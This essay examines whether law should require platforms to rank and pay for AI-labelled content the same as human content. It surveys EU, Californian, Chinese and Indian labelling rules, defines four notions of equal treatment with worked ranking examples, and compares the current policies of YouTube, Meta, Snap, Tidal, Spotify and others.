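# Should Platforms Be Required to Treat Labelled AI Content the Same as Human Content?

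## What AI labels are, how platforms rank content, and what the law requires

An AI label is a notice to users that somebody made or substantially altered a piece of content with artificial intelligence. Both creators and platforms attach these labels. Since 2 August 2026 European Union law has required labels on certain kinds of AI content, and from January 2027 California will require large platforms to show users where a file came from. Platforms mostly decide for themselves how a label affects a post's audience. A parity mandate would limit that discretion by legally barring them from treating labelled AI content worse than human content.

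Neither the European nor the Californian labelling law stops a platform from showing a video to fewer people because it is labelled as AI. For example, two creators with about the same number of followers might post videos of a fox crossing a snowy street on the same platform on the same evening. One filmed hers on a phone, and the other made his with a video generator and labelled it as AI. Even if most viewers could not tell the videos apart, the platform could show his to fewer people because of the label without breaking either law.

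### How a label gets onto a post

The simplest method is to have creators tick a box at upload to declare that AI made or changed the video. This costs almost nothing and works whatever tool the creator used. It fails when creators misunderstand the question, forget or lie, and those who expect the label to lose them viewers have a motive to lie.

It can also go wrong when creators are honest, because one box covers very different uses of AI. The fox clip is wholly AI-generated, meaning a model produced it from instructions alone. A photo of a real fox is AI-assisted if the photographer uses AI to remove a lamppost. If both creators tick the box, the clip and the photo get the same label. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026), in *Understanding AI transparency*, a digest of research for the EU's AI Office, report that people who see a generic "AI-generated" label often assume that AI produced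 the whole thing.

Provenance data is information about a file's origin that travels with the file, so platforms do not have to rely on the creator's honesty. The best-known standard for it is C2PA, named after the industry group that develops it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A video generator that supports C2PA adds a short, cryptographically signed record to each file it saves, giving the tool and usually the date. Platform software can then check the signature to confirm that nobody has changed the record or the video since.

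The signature protects the record against forgery but not against deletion. Someone who screen-records the fox clip gets a new file without the record. Helberger and colleagues point out that ordinary image and video editors may also alter or remove the data, sometimes without the user knowing. Many generators never write a record, so a missing one doesn't show whether a person filmed the video.

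Watermarks are harder to lose. A watermarking tool changes the pixels or sound too slightly for people to notice, but a matching detector can find the changes later. Google's version is SynthID, which Massin (2026) presents as a companion to C2PA in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. A platform without the right detector can't find the watermark. Text is harder to watermark because a short passage has too little room to hide a pattern.

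That leaves the platform to detect AI content itself. It can search uploads for provenance records and watermarks, or it can run a classifier, a model that estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. YouTube has begun to label AI videos automatically, according to *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026). A classifier gives a probability, so the platform has to choose how high it must be before content gets a label. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 of a million uploaded videos are made by AI, and that the classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the human ones. It would label 90,000 AI videos and 18,000 human videos, so one label in six would be wrong. As long as most uploads are human, even a small error rate produces many false labels. The woman with the phone could easily get one, and if labels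 also reduce reach, fewer people would see her upload because of the platform's mistake.

### How a post reaches people

A video passes through four steps on a typical platform, and a platform can treat AI content differently at every one of them.

The platform first hosts the content, which means accepting the file, storing it and letting people with the link watch it. The measures available at this stage are blunt, since the platform can only refuse some AI content, remove it later, or require a label for it to stay up.

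Platforms also decide which posts are eligible for recommendation, and they commonly hold those posts to a stricter standard than posts they merely store. A video can be visible to all of its creator's followers on the creator's page and never appear in anyone else's feed. A platform could exclude wholly AI-generated videos from all recommendations, or only from one place such as the front page. The creator might not notice for some time, because the videos would still be on their page.

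Eligible videos go on to scoring. For each viewer, the software gathers some hundreds or thousands of candidates and predicts how that viewer would respond to each: the chance that she finishes the video, shares it, comments, or asks to see less of the kind. It multiplies each chance by a weight that the platform has chosen and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × chance₁) + (weight₂ × chance₂) + …

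Videos with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. Suppose a platform gives a finished view a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 5. The filmed fox has a 30% chance of a finish and a 2% chance of a share, so it scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. The labelled fox could score lower in at least two ways. The platform might halve the score of anything with an AI label, which gives 0.20. This is demotion, which means showing content to fewer people without removing it. Or the platform might have no rule about AI, but viewers who notice the label might lose interest a little sooner. If finishes drop to 24% and shares to 1.2%, the score is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. If a video needs 0.35 to make the feed that evening, the labelled fox misses it in both cases, and its creator sees the same sharp drop in views.

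A platform can also use the label as an input to its prediction model, which learns how much weight to give it from how people responded to labelled videos in the past. Any resulting change in a video's ranking is neither a deliberate penalty nor simply a response to that video, and this is probably the hardest of the three cases for outsiders to judge.

Small differences at this step can grow. Platforms often show a video to a small audience first, then to more people if the response is good. If the filmed fox triples its audience in each of five rounds, it ends with 243 times its starting audience. If the labelled one starts with the same audience but multiplies it by 2.4 each round, a fifth less, it ends with about 80 times its starting audience, a third as many viewers. Real videos spread less regularly, but the gap compounds in much the same way.

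Finally, many platforms pay creators through shared advertising revenue or bonus funds, under conditions separate from their ranking rules. A platform could host the AI fox and recommend it freely but pay its creator nothing. Viewers would see no difference, at least until creators of such videos stopped making them.

### What Article 50 requires

The EU's rules on AI labels are in Article 50 of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the article divides its duties between providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system, or have one developed, and market it under their own name. Deployers use an AI system under their own authority, but the term excludes anyone whose use is purely personal and non-professional.

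Providers must mark the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect the content as AI-made. They must also ensure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot or similar system, unless that is obvious. Deployers must visibly or audibly label deepfakes, and they must label AI text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest. They cannot rely on the provider's machine-readable mark, because people must be able to perceive the label without special tools by the time they first encounter the content.

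The Act's definition of "deepfake" is broader than the everyday one. It covers AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission counts anything that could plausibly exist as "existing", so a deepfake doesn't have to depict a real person. A realistic AI-generated video of a fox on a street probably qualifies if viewers would take it for real footage. The creator must label it if he earns a regular income from his channel, but he has no duty under Article 50 if he made it for fun. In either case, the company that provides the generator must mark the file.

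The other exceptions are just as uneven:

- For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the deployer still has to disclose the deepfake but may do it in a way that does not spoil the work.
- Text needs no label if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, or an editor has exercised real control over it, and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A spell-check is not enough.
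- Providers need not mark the results of standard editing, such as cropping or noise reduction, or of changes that leave the meaning substantially intact.

The limits of the last of these are unclear. The table of examples in Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to the article, lists turning a colour photograph black and white both as an exempt standard edit and as a change too substantial for the second exemption. AI translation is not exempt as an insubstantial change, which may surprise writers who use it to translate their own work.

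Some AI-made content needs no label, such as a news article that an editor has checked or a cartoon that nobody would mistake for reality. This content would fall outside both a parity mandate that protected only labelled posts and a platform penalty that applied only to them.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market by then had a grace period to start marking output, which ended on 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

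The Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 June 2026 to show companies how to comply. Independent experts wrote it, and signing is voluntary. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), the code starts from the premise that no single marking technique is good enough yet. Providers who sign therefore agree to put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on most content that people share online, and to offer a detection tool, usually free. According to Orrick, providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection systems work with one another, and text under 200 tokens (very roughly 150 English words) needs no watermark because nobody can yet embed one reliably.

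Deployers who sign the Code agree to use an EU icon with the letters "AI", or an equivalent. On a video, the icon must appear at the start, after interruptions and at regular intervals. The European Commission (2026) reported that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Google and Meta, which run some of the world's largest feeds. Both signed the half for providers. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) lists commitments for providers and deployers on marking, detection, label design, staff training and editorial review, but none on ranking.

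Article 50 also places few duties on platforms that carry other people's AI videos. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, as the law firm Covington pointed out, the Commission took the view that a platform that only spreads such content is not a deployer, because it has no authority over the system that made it. The Commission did encourage platforms to preserve the marks. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines also exclude the recommender systems behind feeds from the duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine, because these systems do not converse with anyone.

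### California, China and India

California goes further on platforms. Its AI Transparency Act, operative since 2 August 2026, covers images, video and audio but not text, and first applied to the makers of generative systems. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes a version that required providers with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden disclosures, offer users a visible one and supply a free detection tool. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two amendments on 30 September. One, SB 1000, immediately removed the million-user threshold and shifted the emphasis from visible disclosures to embedded ones, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* quotes the amendment's finding that "AI provenance technology is still developing".

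The other amendment, AB 2713, changes the duties of large platforms from 1 January 2027. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which first created those duties, defines a large platform as a social network, file-sharing service, mass messaging service or search engine with more than two million monthly users. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), requires these platforms to detect provenance data in the content they distribute, show users whether the data identifies a file as AI-made or camera-made, and let users inspect the data. Platforms must not knowingly remove the data, where technically feasible, but they may ignore data that does not follow a widely adopted standard. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a new violation.

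China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. As issued, they require platforms to label a post as AI-generated if the file's metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform only detects traces of AI. India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Large social media platforms there must ask uploaders to declare synthetic content, check their answers by technical means, and label the content they confirm is synthetic.

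All these laws govern disclosure. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, Article 50 is meant to help people make informed decisions and calibrate their trust. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* interprets the article as requiring transparency about AI rather than restricting it. Whether a platform buries the labelled fox or puts it on the front page, it complies with Article 50, and with AB 2713 too, so long as it displays the provenance data.

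California's law may make unequal treatment easier. To meet the January deadline, a large platform has to build a system that checks every upload for signs of AI origin. The platform could then use that information in the scoring step with little extra engineering, and AB 2713 does not restrict this. A legislature that wanted equal treatment would have to add a rule requiring it, and would first have to decide which of the four steps the rule covers.

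## Four things that equal treatment could mean

A law that only told platforms to treat labelled AI content equally could mean at least four things. It might require platforms to apply the same conditions to AI and human posts when hosting, recommending and paying for them. It might bar platforms from using the label in ranking, or go further and bar them from using any sign of AI origin. Or it might require that the labelled fox video end up with as many viewers as the filmed one. A platform can satisfy some of these rules while breaking others.

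To distinguish the four meanings, let s(x, ℓ) be the score a platform gives a post for one viewer, where ℓ is 1 if the post has an AI label and 0 if it doesn't. x is all the other data the platform has on the post, including its picture and sound, caption, account, provenance data, any AI detector's output, and earlier viewers' responses.

### The definitions

Equal eligibility means that a platform hosts, recommends and pays for labelled AI content on the same conditions as human content. If e(x, ℓ) is 1 when a post qualifies and 0 when it doesn't, the condition at each of those three gates is

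e(x, 1) = e(x, 0) for every x.

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, does not meet this standard. Since July 2026, according to Snap's *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight*, wholly AI-generated videos cannot be recommended in Spotlight, its short-video feed. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports a nearly opposite policy at Facebook and Instagram. They announced on 2 December that they would limit the reach of realistic AI content that lacks a label and lift the limit once the creator adds one.

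Applying the same conditions to all content could still exclude AI content. For example, a platform could require every recommended video to show footage from a real camera, which no wholly AI-generated video can do. A serious eligibility rule would therefore have to prohibit platforms from making AI origin a condition, directly or indirectly.

Label-blind ranking means that the ranking system does not use the label as an input:

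s(x, 1) = s(x, 0) for every x.

An auditor with access to the platform could test whether a label affects a post's score by flipping the label in the database and holding everything else fixed. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* promises that a disclosure label alone does not change how YouTube recommends a video or whether the video can earn money. The promise covers only the label, so YouTube could keep it and still use the output of its automatic AI detector in ranking.

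Origin-blind ranking closes that gap. The ranking system uses neither the label nor any detector or stand-in for AI origin. Split x into c, the content and people's response to it, and d, which holds detector results, provenance data and any other stand-in. The condition is that the score depends on c alone:

s(c, d, ℓ) = s(c) for every d and ℓ.

It is hard to decide what belongs in d. A provenance record clearly does, and an account's posting rate or a clip length typical of one video generator might. Even c can reveal a post's origin. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows this for decisions about people, such as hiring. Suppose that a characteristic z, say gender, can be worked out from the rest of the data, x, so that z = g(x). Then any rule f(x, z) that uses gender openly makes exactly the same decisions as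 the rule f(x, g(x)), which never takes gender as an input. A ranker that processes the whole video could penalise AI origin in the same way, without taking origin as an input. A regulator would therefore learn little from the list of inputs and would have to compare the scores of matched human and AI posts.

Equal reach is a condition on results. It holds when as many people see labelled AI content of a given quality as see human content of that quality:

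average reach of labelled AI posts of quality q = average reach of human posts of quality q, for every q.

Computer scientists have studied rules similar to this one for years. The simplest, in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018), requires that two groups of documents get the same average exposure, regardless of quality. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) comes closer, requiring that documents of comparable relevance get comparable exposure.

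What this definition requires depends on who measures quality. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) reports that most fairness definitions that consider merit treat the system's own usefulness score as accurate, and that people's idea of merit depends on their worldview. On a video platform, the usefulness score is mostly predicted engagement, which already includes viewers' reaction to the label. If viewers stop watching the labelled fox video sooner because of its label, its measured quality falls, and equal reach doesn't require the platform to make up for it. The definition would correct for the label's effect only if quality meant what viewers would think of the video without the label. A platform could estimate that by hiding the label from some viewers, but labelling laws exist to prevent this.

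### Which implies which

Origin-blind ranking is also label-blind, because a ranker that uses no sign of AI origin does not use the label. This is the only case in which one of the four definitions, as they stand, implies another.

A platform can meet every condition of equal eligibility and still rank labelled content lower. Suppose it computes s(x, ℓ) = f(x) + bℓ, where f(x) is the ordinary score and b is a fixed adjustment for labelled posts. With b = −0.2, the labelled fox's score falls from 0.40 to 0.20, the same demotion as before.

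Setting b to zero makes the ranking label-blind, but the platform can bring the penalty back through a detector. If d is a classifier's estimate of the chance that AI made the video, the platform might score posts as f(x) − 0.2d. At d = 0.95, the fox video loses 0.19 and ends at 0.21, about where it was under the label penalty. Flipping the label doesn't change the score, so the auditor's test doesn't detect the penalty.

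Blind ranking does not guarantee eligibility either. A platform could remove AI videos from the candidate pool and rank the rest without using any sign of origin, or it could rank all videos that way but refuse to pay for the AI ones. If exclusion from recommendations is counted as a score of minus infinity, a label-blind rule would forbid excluding posts by label, but it still wouldn't cover payment. Equal reach doesn't guarantee payment either, and it usually requires the platform to use labels in ranking.

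### How a blind ranker produces unequal audiences

Some platforms, including Instagram, widen a video's audience in stages (Instagram, *Helping creators of all sizes break through*, 2025). In a simple model, the first round reaches 1,000 people, and each later round's audience equals the previous round's times 25 times the engagement rate. If 5% of viewers engage with the fox video when it has no label, each round is 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 times the size of the last. If a label that some viewers dislike lowers engagement to 4%, the multiplier is 25 × 0.04 = 1, and each round reaches only 1,000 people.

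| Round | Audience at 5% engagement | Audience at 4% engagement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,953 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 2,441 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 3,052 | 1,000 |
| Total | about 11,260 | 6,000 |

A 20% gap in engagement has become a 47% gap in reach, and four more rounds would widen it to 70%. The ranker used only engagement, so it was origin-blind in every round.

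The 5% and 4% figures are invented, and the real gap may be smaller or absent. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos on TikTok, and *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises experiments in which labels barely changed engagement. Label-blind ranking fails to deliver equal reach only when viewers mind the label.

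In that case the platform could restore equality by showing the labelled video to 31.25 new people per engagement instead of 25, or by starting it with about 1,880 people instead of 1,000. It could also reduce the unlabelled video's reach by giving it only 20 new people per engagement, so that both end at 6,000. Each option requires the ranker to use the label and favour labelled posts, which means b must be positive in the formula above.

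The extra 5,260 or so showings displace other people's posts. If those posts would have drawn 5% engagement, the platform gives up only about 53 engagements on this one video. But *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* warns that forcing equal exposure can make a ranking much less useful, and here the loss falls on viewers who had already shown that they preferred to watch something else. Equal reach would require platforms to boost AI content against audiences' choices.

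A platform could try to equalise reach by training a ranker until the gap closes, without letting it see the label when it ranks videos. Lipton and colleagues tested the equivalent on simulated hiring data, in which past employers had hired purely on work experience and women averaged 5 years of it against 11 for men. A model that used gender in training, but not when making decisions, reached near-parity by favouring long hair. It rejected some short-haired women and selected some long-haired men. A video ranker trained this way would probably favour features common in AI videos, which would lift some human videos and miss AI videos with a plainer style. Lipton and colleagues also proved that, for a given degree of equality, openly setting a separate threshold for each group is the most accurate method. A legislature that wants equal reach should therefore let platforms use the label openly.

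### What happens when the ranker retrains

The arithmetic above holds the ranker fixed. Real recommenders retrain on what people watched, so a small change in ranking can outlast its cause.

The best evidence comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), a study of one of China's largest short-video platforms. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted short clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It added a small constant to the clips' scores for a random tenth of its users, and removed the boost for each user once a clip had appeared. The method has the same form as f(x) + bℓ, with "sleep reminder" in place of the AI label.

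The boost was meant to get people to go to bed, and it altered at most about one in 400 of a user's daily recommendations. In a sample of 200,000 people, half of them from the boosted group, late-night use of the app was 14.75% higher in that group and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the boost ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Games, anime and sport also took a larger share of recommendations, and books and cars a smaller one, although the platform had boosted none of those categories.

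Luo and colleagues think the recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn how much they liked it, and that the boost generated the missing data, which later updates used. They also tested a rival explanation, that the clips worked as advertising. A category's share of recommendations rose with its closeness to celebrity content, as their own explanation predicts, but people's willingness to watch what was recommended did not follow that pattern. They cannot fully rule out that the clips made people fonder of the app in general, so they call the evidence consistent with recommender learning. The experiment tested a boost to celebrity clips, not AI labels, and Luo and colleagues leave the opposite intervention, pushing content down, to future research.

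If the mechanism carries over, a label-blind mandate might not undo the effects of earlier demotion. Suppose a platform demotes labelled videos for a year and then a law forbids it to use the label. The model would still have little data on who enjoys those creators' work, so its low estimates for their accounts could persist. The platform might have to show their videos more for a while to collect that data. Passing one audit would not show that the correction will last, either. The review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reports simulations in which corrections that worked at first failed after many rounds of retraining.

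### Five hard cases

If a photographer uses AI to remove a lamppost from a picture of a real fox, most platforms won't label the picture. Harrison Dupré describes a Meta rule under which minimally edited images need no label. According to Meta's help page from earlier in 2026, a photo edited with AI may carry a hidden signal while the post shows no label. Because the fox photo has no label, neither a mandate that protects labelled content nor label-blind ranking would help it. A ranker could still use the hidden signal, and only origin-blind ranking would prevent that. Snap promises that edited content stays eligible for recommendation, but mentions only Snapchat's own AI tools.

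The line is harder to draw in video. YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* exempts sharpening, colour adjustment and repair, but requires disclosure when a realistic video alters footage of a real place. Removing a lamppost from a street scene could fall under either rule. When in doubt, creators seem not to disclose. Stanusch and colleagues found AI labels or disclosures on 53% of wholly AI videos on TikTok, but on only 17% of those that mixed AI with ordinary footage.

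When a model translates a person's essay, the ideas are the author's but every sentence is the machine's. European law requires the tool's output to be marked, whereas YouTube doesn't ask creators to disclose that they dubbed their own videos with a clone of their own voice. Ranking is a subtler problem, because text rankers can score machine prose differently even without a label or a detector. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) tested 13 search models on human passages paired with AI rewrites of the same meaning, and traced a preference for the AI versions to how engineers train such models to judge relevance. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that training on one popular search dataset consistently pushed models towards AI text, while training on another, written by people, pushed them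 towards human text.

These are search models, and social feeds may behave differently. Still, a platform could rank the translated essay higher or lower because of training data chosen without AI in mind. Whether that breaks an origin-blind rule depends on whether the rule governs inputs or effects. An easy way to test for the effect is by paying a person to translate the same essay and comparing the two scores.

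The next case is a song whose tune and words were written by a person, but whose vocals were generated by a model for an invented singer. Meta requires a label on songs with AI-generated vocals, so the whole song gets one. Facebook also marks pages built around an AI-generated person as "AI-generated", so a rule that covered labels on posts but not on accounts would let the ranker penalise the song through the singer's page. Equal reach has a more basic problem here, because measuring the song's quality can't show why listeners might lose interest on learning that the singer doesn't exist. They may be reacting unfairly to a label, or they may have wanted a real person to follow.

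Suppose an account posts 500 labelled videos a day on a platform that allows any account 50. The limit satisfies equal eligibility and label-blind ranking, but in practice it would mostly affect AI content. Of the 140 AI videos that Stanusch and colleagues found in TikTok search results, 121 came from accounts that specialise in such content, and these accounts post in quantity to find something that spreads. Read literally, an origin-blind rule might treat posting volume as a stand-in for AI origin and forbid any ranker from using it, so platforms would lose an ordinary defence against spam. Discrimination law has the same difficulty with tests that look neutral. Lipton and colleagues give the example of literacy tests for voters, which count as intentional discrimination when officials use them as a proxy. Under a similar approach, the question would be whether the platform would keep its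 limit if people had filmed all 500 videos. A limit that also restricts a busy newsroom or a football-clips account would probably pass.

Equal reach has a strange result for this account because it is defined per video. Using the numbers in the table, 500 videos with a full audience each would be shown about 5.6 million times a day, and the limit would be a violation. Defining equal reach per account would remove the reward for volume, but a person who posts one good video a month would then be due the same audience as one who posts daily.

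The last case is a user who switches AI content off. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) documents that some platforms already let users control how much of it their feeds contain. The switch relies on the label, so a strictly label-blind ranker could not apply it, and an origin-blind ranker could not use a detector to find the unlabelled AI videos that the user also wanted removed. The sensible fix is to apply both rules to the platform's own choices and exempt the user's. Equal reach cannot be fixed this way. If a quarter of users switched AI off, the platform would have to show labelled videos a third more often to everyone else to compensate, so people who had left the setting alone would get more AI content because others wanted less. The default also matters, since a platform that turned AI content off by default would be demoting it by making the choice for its users.

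## How platforms treat labelled AI content now

How an AI label affects a creator depends on the platform. YouTube says it doesn't penalise labelled videos. Instagram and Facebook may stop recommending a realistic AI video that lacks a label, so adding one protects its reach. Snapchat no longer recommends wholly AI-generated videos in its short-video feed, labelled or not, and the music service Tidal will delete tracks made entirely by AI from 9 December 2026. Most of these rules date from the second half of 2026, and the companies wrote them without any legal requirement on how to rank AI content.

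### Where a label costs nothing

On 27 May 2026, YouTube promised that "a disclosure label alone" would change neither recommendation nor pay. If it keeps that promise, labelled videos get both equal eligibility and label-blind ranking. However, Gamble reports in *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles* that generic, repetitive or template-based videos, including some built around AI personas, may not qualify to earn money on YouTube. YouTube can refuse to pay for a labelled video on those grounds without breaking its promise, because it isn't acting on the label.

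On the same day, YouTube made its label for realistic AI content more visible by moving it directly below the player on long videos and onto the picture itself in Shorts, its short-video feed. More viewers will notice it there, so any dislike of AI content will reduce a video's reach more, even if the ranking system ignores the label.

YouTube also began to apply the label itself when its systems detect significant photorealistic use of AI and the creator has not said whether they used it. A creator whose real footage is wrongly labelled can remove the label by correcting the video's disclosure status. Creators cannot remove it from videos made with YouTube's own AI tools, or from files whose C2PA data records that AI generated them entirely.

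LinkedIn and TikTok probably belong with YouTube, though the evidence for them is thinner and older. *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, which surveyed the published rules of 40 platforms in spring 2025, lists nine that limited the posting or sale of AI content as such, and neither company is among them. Both have since added narrower measures. Gamble reports that LinkedIn users can now flag a post as "Seems like AI slop", and that TikTok Shop, TikTok's retail arm, has banned AI-generated content from live streams. LinkedIn's flag depends on readers' impressions, so they could flag a person's bland writing and leave a good labelled post alone.

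### Where hiding AI use costs reach

On 31 August 2026, Instagram renamed its voluntary "AI creator" label "AI-generated profile" and said it would limit the reach of accounts that feature an AI-generated person without the label. According to Net Influencer's *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles*, accounts that add the label on their own initiative keep their distribution unchanged. If Instagram detects an unlabelled account, that account can become ineligible for Reels and Explore, where people come across accounts they don't follow, until it adds the label or wins an appeal. People who use AI only "as part of their creative process", for instance to edit photos or help with captions, don't need the label. Bell (2026) pointed out in *Instagram Will Demote AI-Generated Influencers If They Don't Clearly Label Their Account* that Instagram did nothing at that stage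 about other kinds of low-quality AI content, commonly called AI slop.

On 2 December Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, extended the approach to realistic AI content from any account on either platform. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026), the rule took effect immediately and added photorealistic still images to the video and audio that already needed a label. Earlier in the year, Meta had given a picture of a person riding a bull as an example of content that didn't need a label. Meta notifies creators when it limits their reach, and they can ask for a review if they think it made a mistake. Accounts that keep posting unlabelled AI content will no longer appear in recommendations to new people. Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the rule well, given how much AI slop its feeds already carry.

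If the man who generated the fox video labels it, Meta makes it eligible for recommendation, just like the filmed one. The two videos are then equally eligible, but Meta's policy still violates the formula e(x, 1) = e(x, 0), because the AI video would lose its eligibility without the label. A law that adopted the formula would ban Meta's penalty for hiding AI use as well as other platforms' penalties for disclosing it. The law should instead require e(x, 1) ≥ e(x, 0), so that a label never makes a post less eligible. A rule requiring label-blind ranking should be changed in the same way.

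Meta's commitments on ranking are narrower than YouTube's. Instagram promised that labelling a profile would not change its distribution. Adding the label to an individual post makes it eligible for recommendation again, but the post can still rank low.

### Where AI content loses its recommendations

Snap's Spotlight rule, announced on 31 July 2026, depends on how the creator made the video, so labelling an AI video doesn't exempt it. Labelling can even put the creator at a disadvantage, because it identifies the video as AI-made. An unlabelled AI video may go undetected, since Snap concedes that "No detection system is perfect". The rule's exception for edited content names only Snapchat's own AI tools, which favours the company's products.

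Since January 2025 Deezer, a French music service, has used a detector to find fully AI-generated tracks. It keeps every track the detector identifies out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. Listeners can still search for the tracks and play them. The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music* (2026) reports that Deezer withholds payment only for fraudulent streams. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (April 2026) calls the exclusion "a first step". *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* (Boles, 2026) reports that Deezer also plans to let users hide AI tracks from search by the end of the year.

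As of spring 2025, the writing platform Medium kept fully AI-generated articles out of its wider distribution and barred AI writing, "disclosed as such or not", from the programme that pays writers for paywalled stories. Writers expelled from the programme for breaking this rule could not appeal. Reddit and the Japanese art site Pixiv also barred AI content from earning money.

### Where AI content loses its place altogether

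Tidal announced a label for AI-generated music and then a ban on it within five months. On 29 June 2026 it said that it would tag wholly AI-generated music and pay "no royalties" for it, as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. In August, Tidal still told listeners in its *AI Policy* that the service "allows AI-generated music on the platform". On 24 November it gave 15 days' notice that it would remove all AI-generated music.

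Tidal lets tracks that people made with some help from AI stay on the platform, according to Giella (2026) in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*. Boles reports that Tidal expects to delete about 29 million songs by the start of 2027. It will also refuse tracks from distributors, the companies that deliver artists' music to streaming services, if the accompanying data states that only AI tools made them. A distributor that truthfully discloses this will therefore have the track rejected, though it might get the track accepted by leaving the field blank if the detector misses it.

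The detector will also tag some human-made tracks as AI. Boles reports that the head of Ircam Amplify, the firm that supplies it, puts its false positive rate below 0.02%. Tidal has already tagged 27 million tracks as AI, or 6.3% of its catalogue, which implies that about 400 million are untagged. If the true rate were 0.02% and Tidal had scanned everything, it would have wrongly tagged some 80,000 human-made tracks. Under the June policy, those artists would have lost royalties and had an unwelcome badge put on their music. From December, the penalty is removal of the recording from the service, and Boles found no mention of an appeals process in the coverage of the ban.

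The music shop Bandcamp had already banned AI music in January 2026, and its rule is stricter than Tidal's. It covers anything "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI", according to Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026). Sources disagree on how Qobuz, another music service, treats AI music. The Fader says it prohibits music made entirely by AI, while Giella says it labels AI music and keeps it out of recommendations.

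Some text platforms go further. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, bans AI-generated and AI-assisted answers. The review site Yelp forbids people to use a chatbot even to draft a review.

### Spotify's partial reversal

On 25 September 2025 Spotify announced credits that would let artists disclose where they had used AI in a track, such as in the vocals, instruments or post-production. It said this was not about "down-ranking tracks for disclosing information about how they were made", and that "all music is treated equally, regardless of the tools used to make it". The same announcement introduced a filter that would stop recommending spam, such as mass uploads and duplicates.

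Early in 2026, subscribers complained on Reddit that AI songs were turning up in Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalised weekly playlist. Some suspected Spotify of pushing AI music to avoid paying artists, though their only evidence was how often it appeared. Spotify said in a statement to TechRadar that it "does not promote or penalize tracks created using AI tools" (*AI music is flooding Spotify, and subscribers are furious*).

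On 11 August, Carman (2026) reported in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI* that Spotify would put an "AI Persona" badge on profiles whose public identity may be AI-generated and does not represent a real person. Spotify said that by default it "will not include AI Personas in any editorial or algorithmic recommendations". According to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026), their music now reaches only people who follow them or look for them.

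Artists on Spotify can declare an AI Persona themselves. Spotify's reviewers also look for profiles that use photorealistic AI-generated identities, starting with artists above a certain audience size, and those artists can appeal. The badge went live in mid-September.

The reversal is partial because the new rule depends on who the artist appears to be. Spotify says the badge is "not about how the music was made". A guitarist who performs under her own name and photograph but generates an entire track with a model gets no badge, and Spotify should recommend the track like any other if it keeps its 2025 promise. A songwriter who writes, plays and sings everything himself, but releases it under the name and photorealistic face of an invented singer, would lose his recommendations even though the music contains no AI. If he gave the singer a cartoon face, he would probably keep them, since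 the reviewers look for photorealistic identities.

Spotify's two rules can have different effects on a song with human words and a generated voice. Crediting the AI vocals shouldn't lead to any penalty, but if the voice belongs to an invented singer with a lifelike portrait, Spotify stops recommending the song because of the singer's profile.

Spotify announced no change to hosting or pay. People can still upload and earn from tracks made with other companies' generators (Tubefilter, 2026). But in the August announcement, Spotify also said "we tune our algorithms to highlight authentic human artists", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier promises. Raising some artists in a ranking lowers the rest. Spotify could reply that human artists may use whatever tools they like, so it still treats all tools equally. Even so, its ranking now takes into account whether there is a person behind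 the music.

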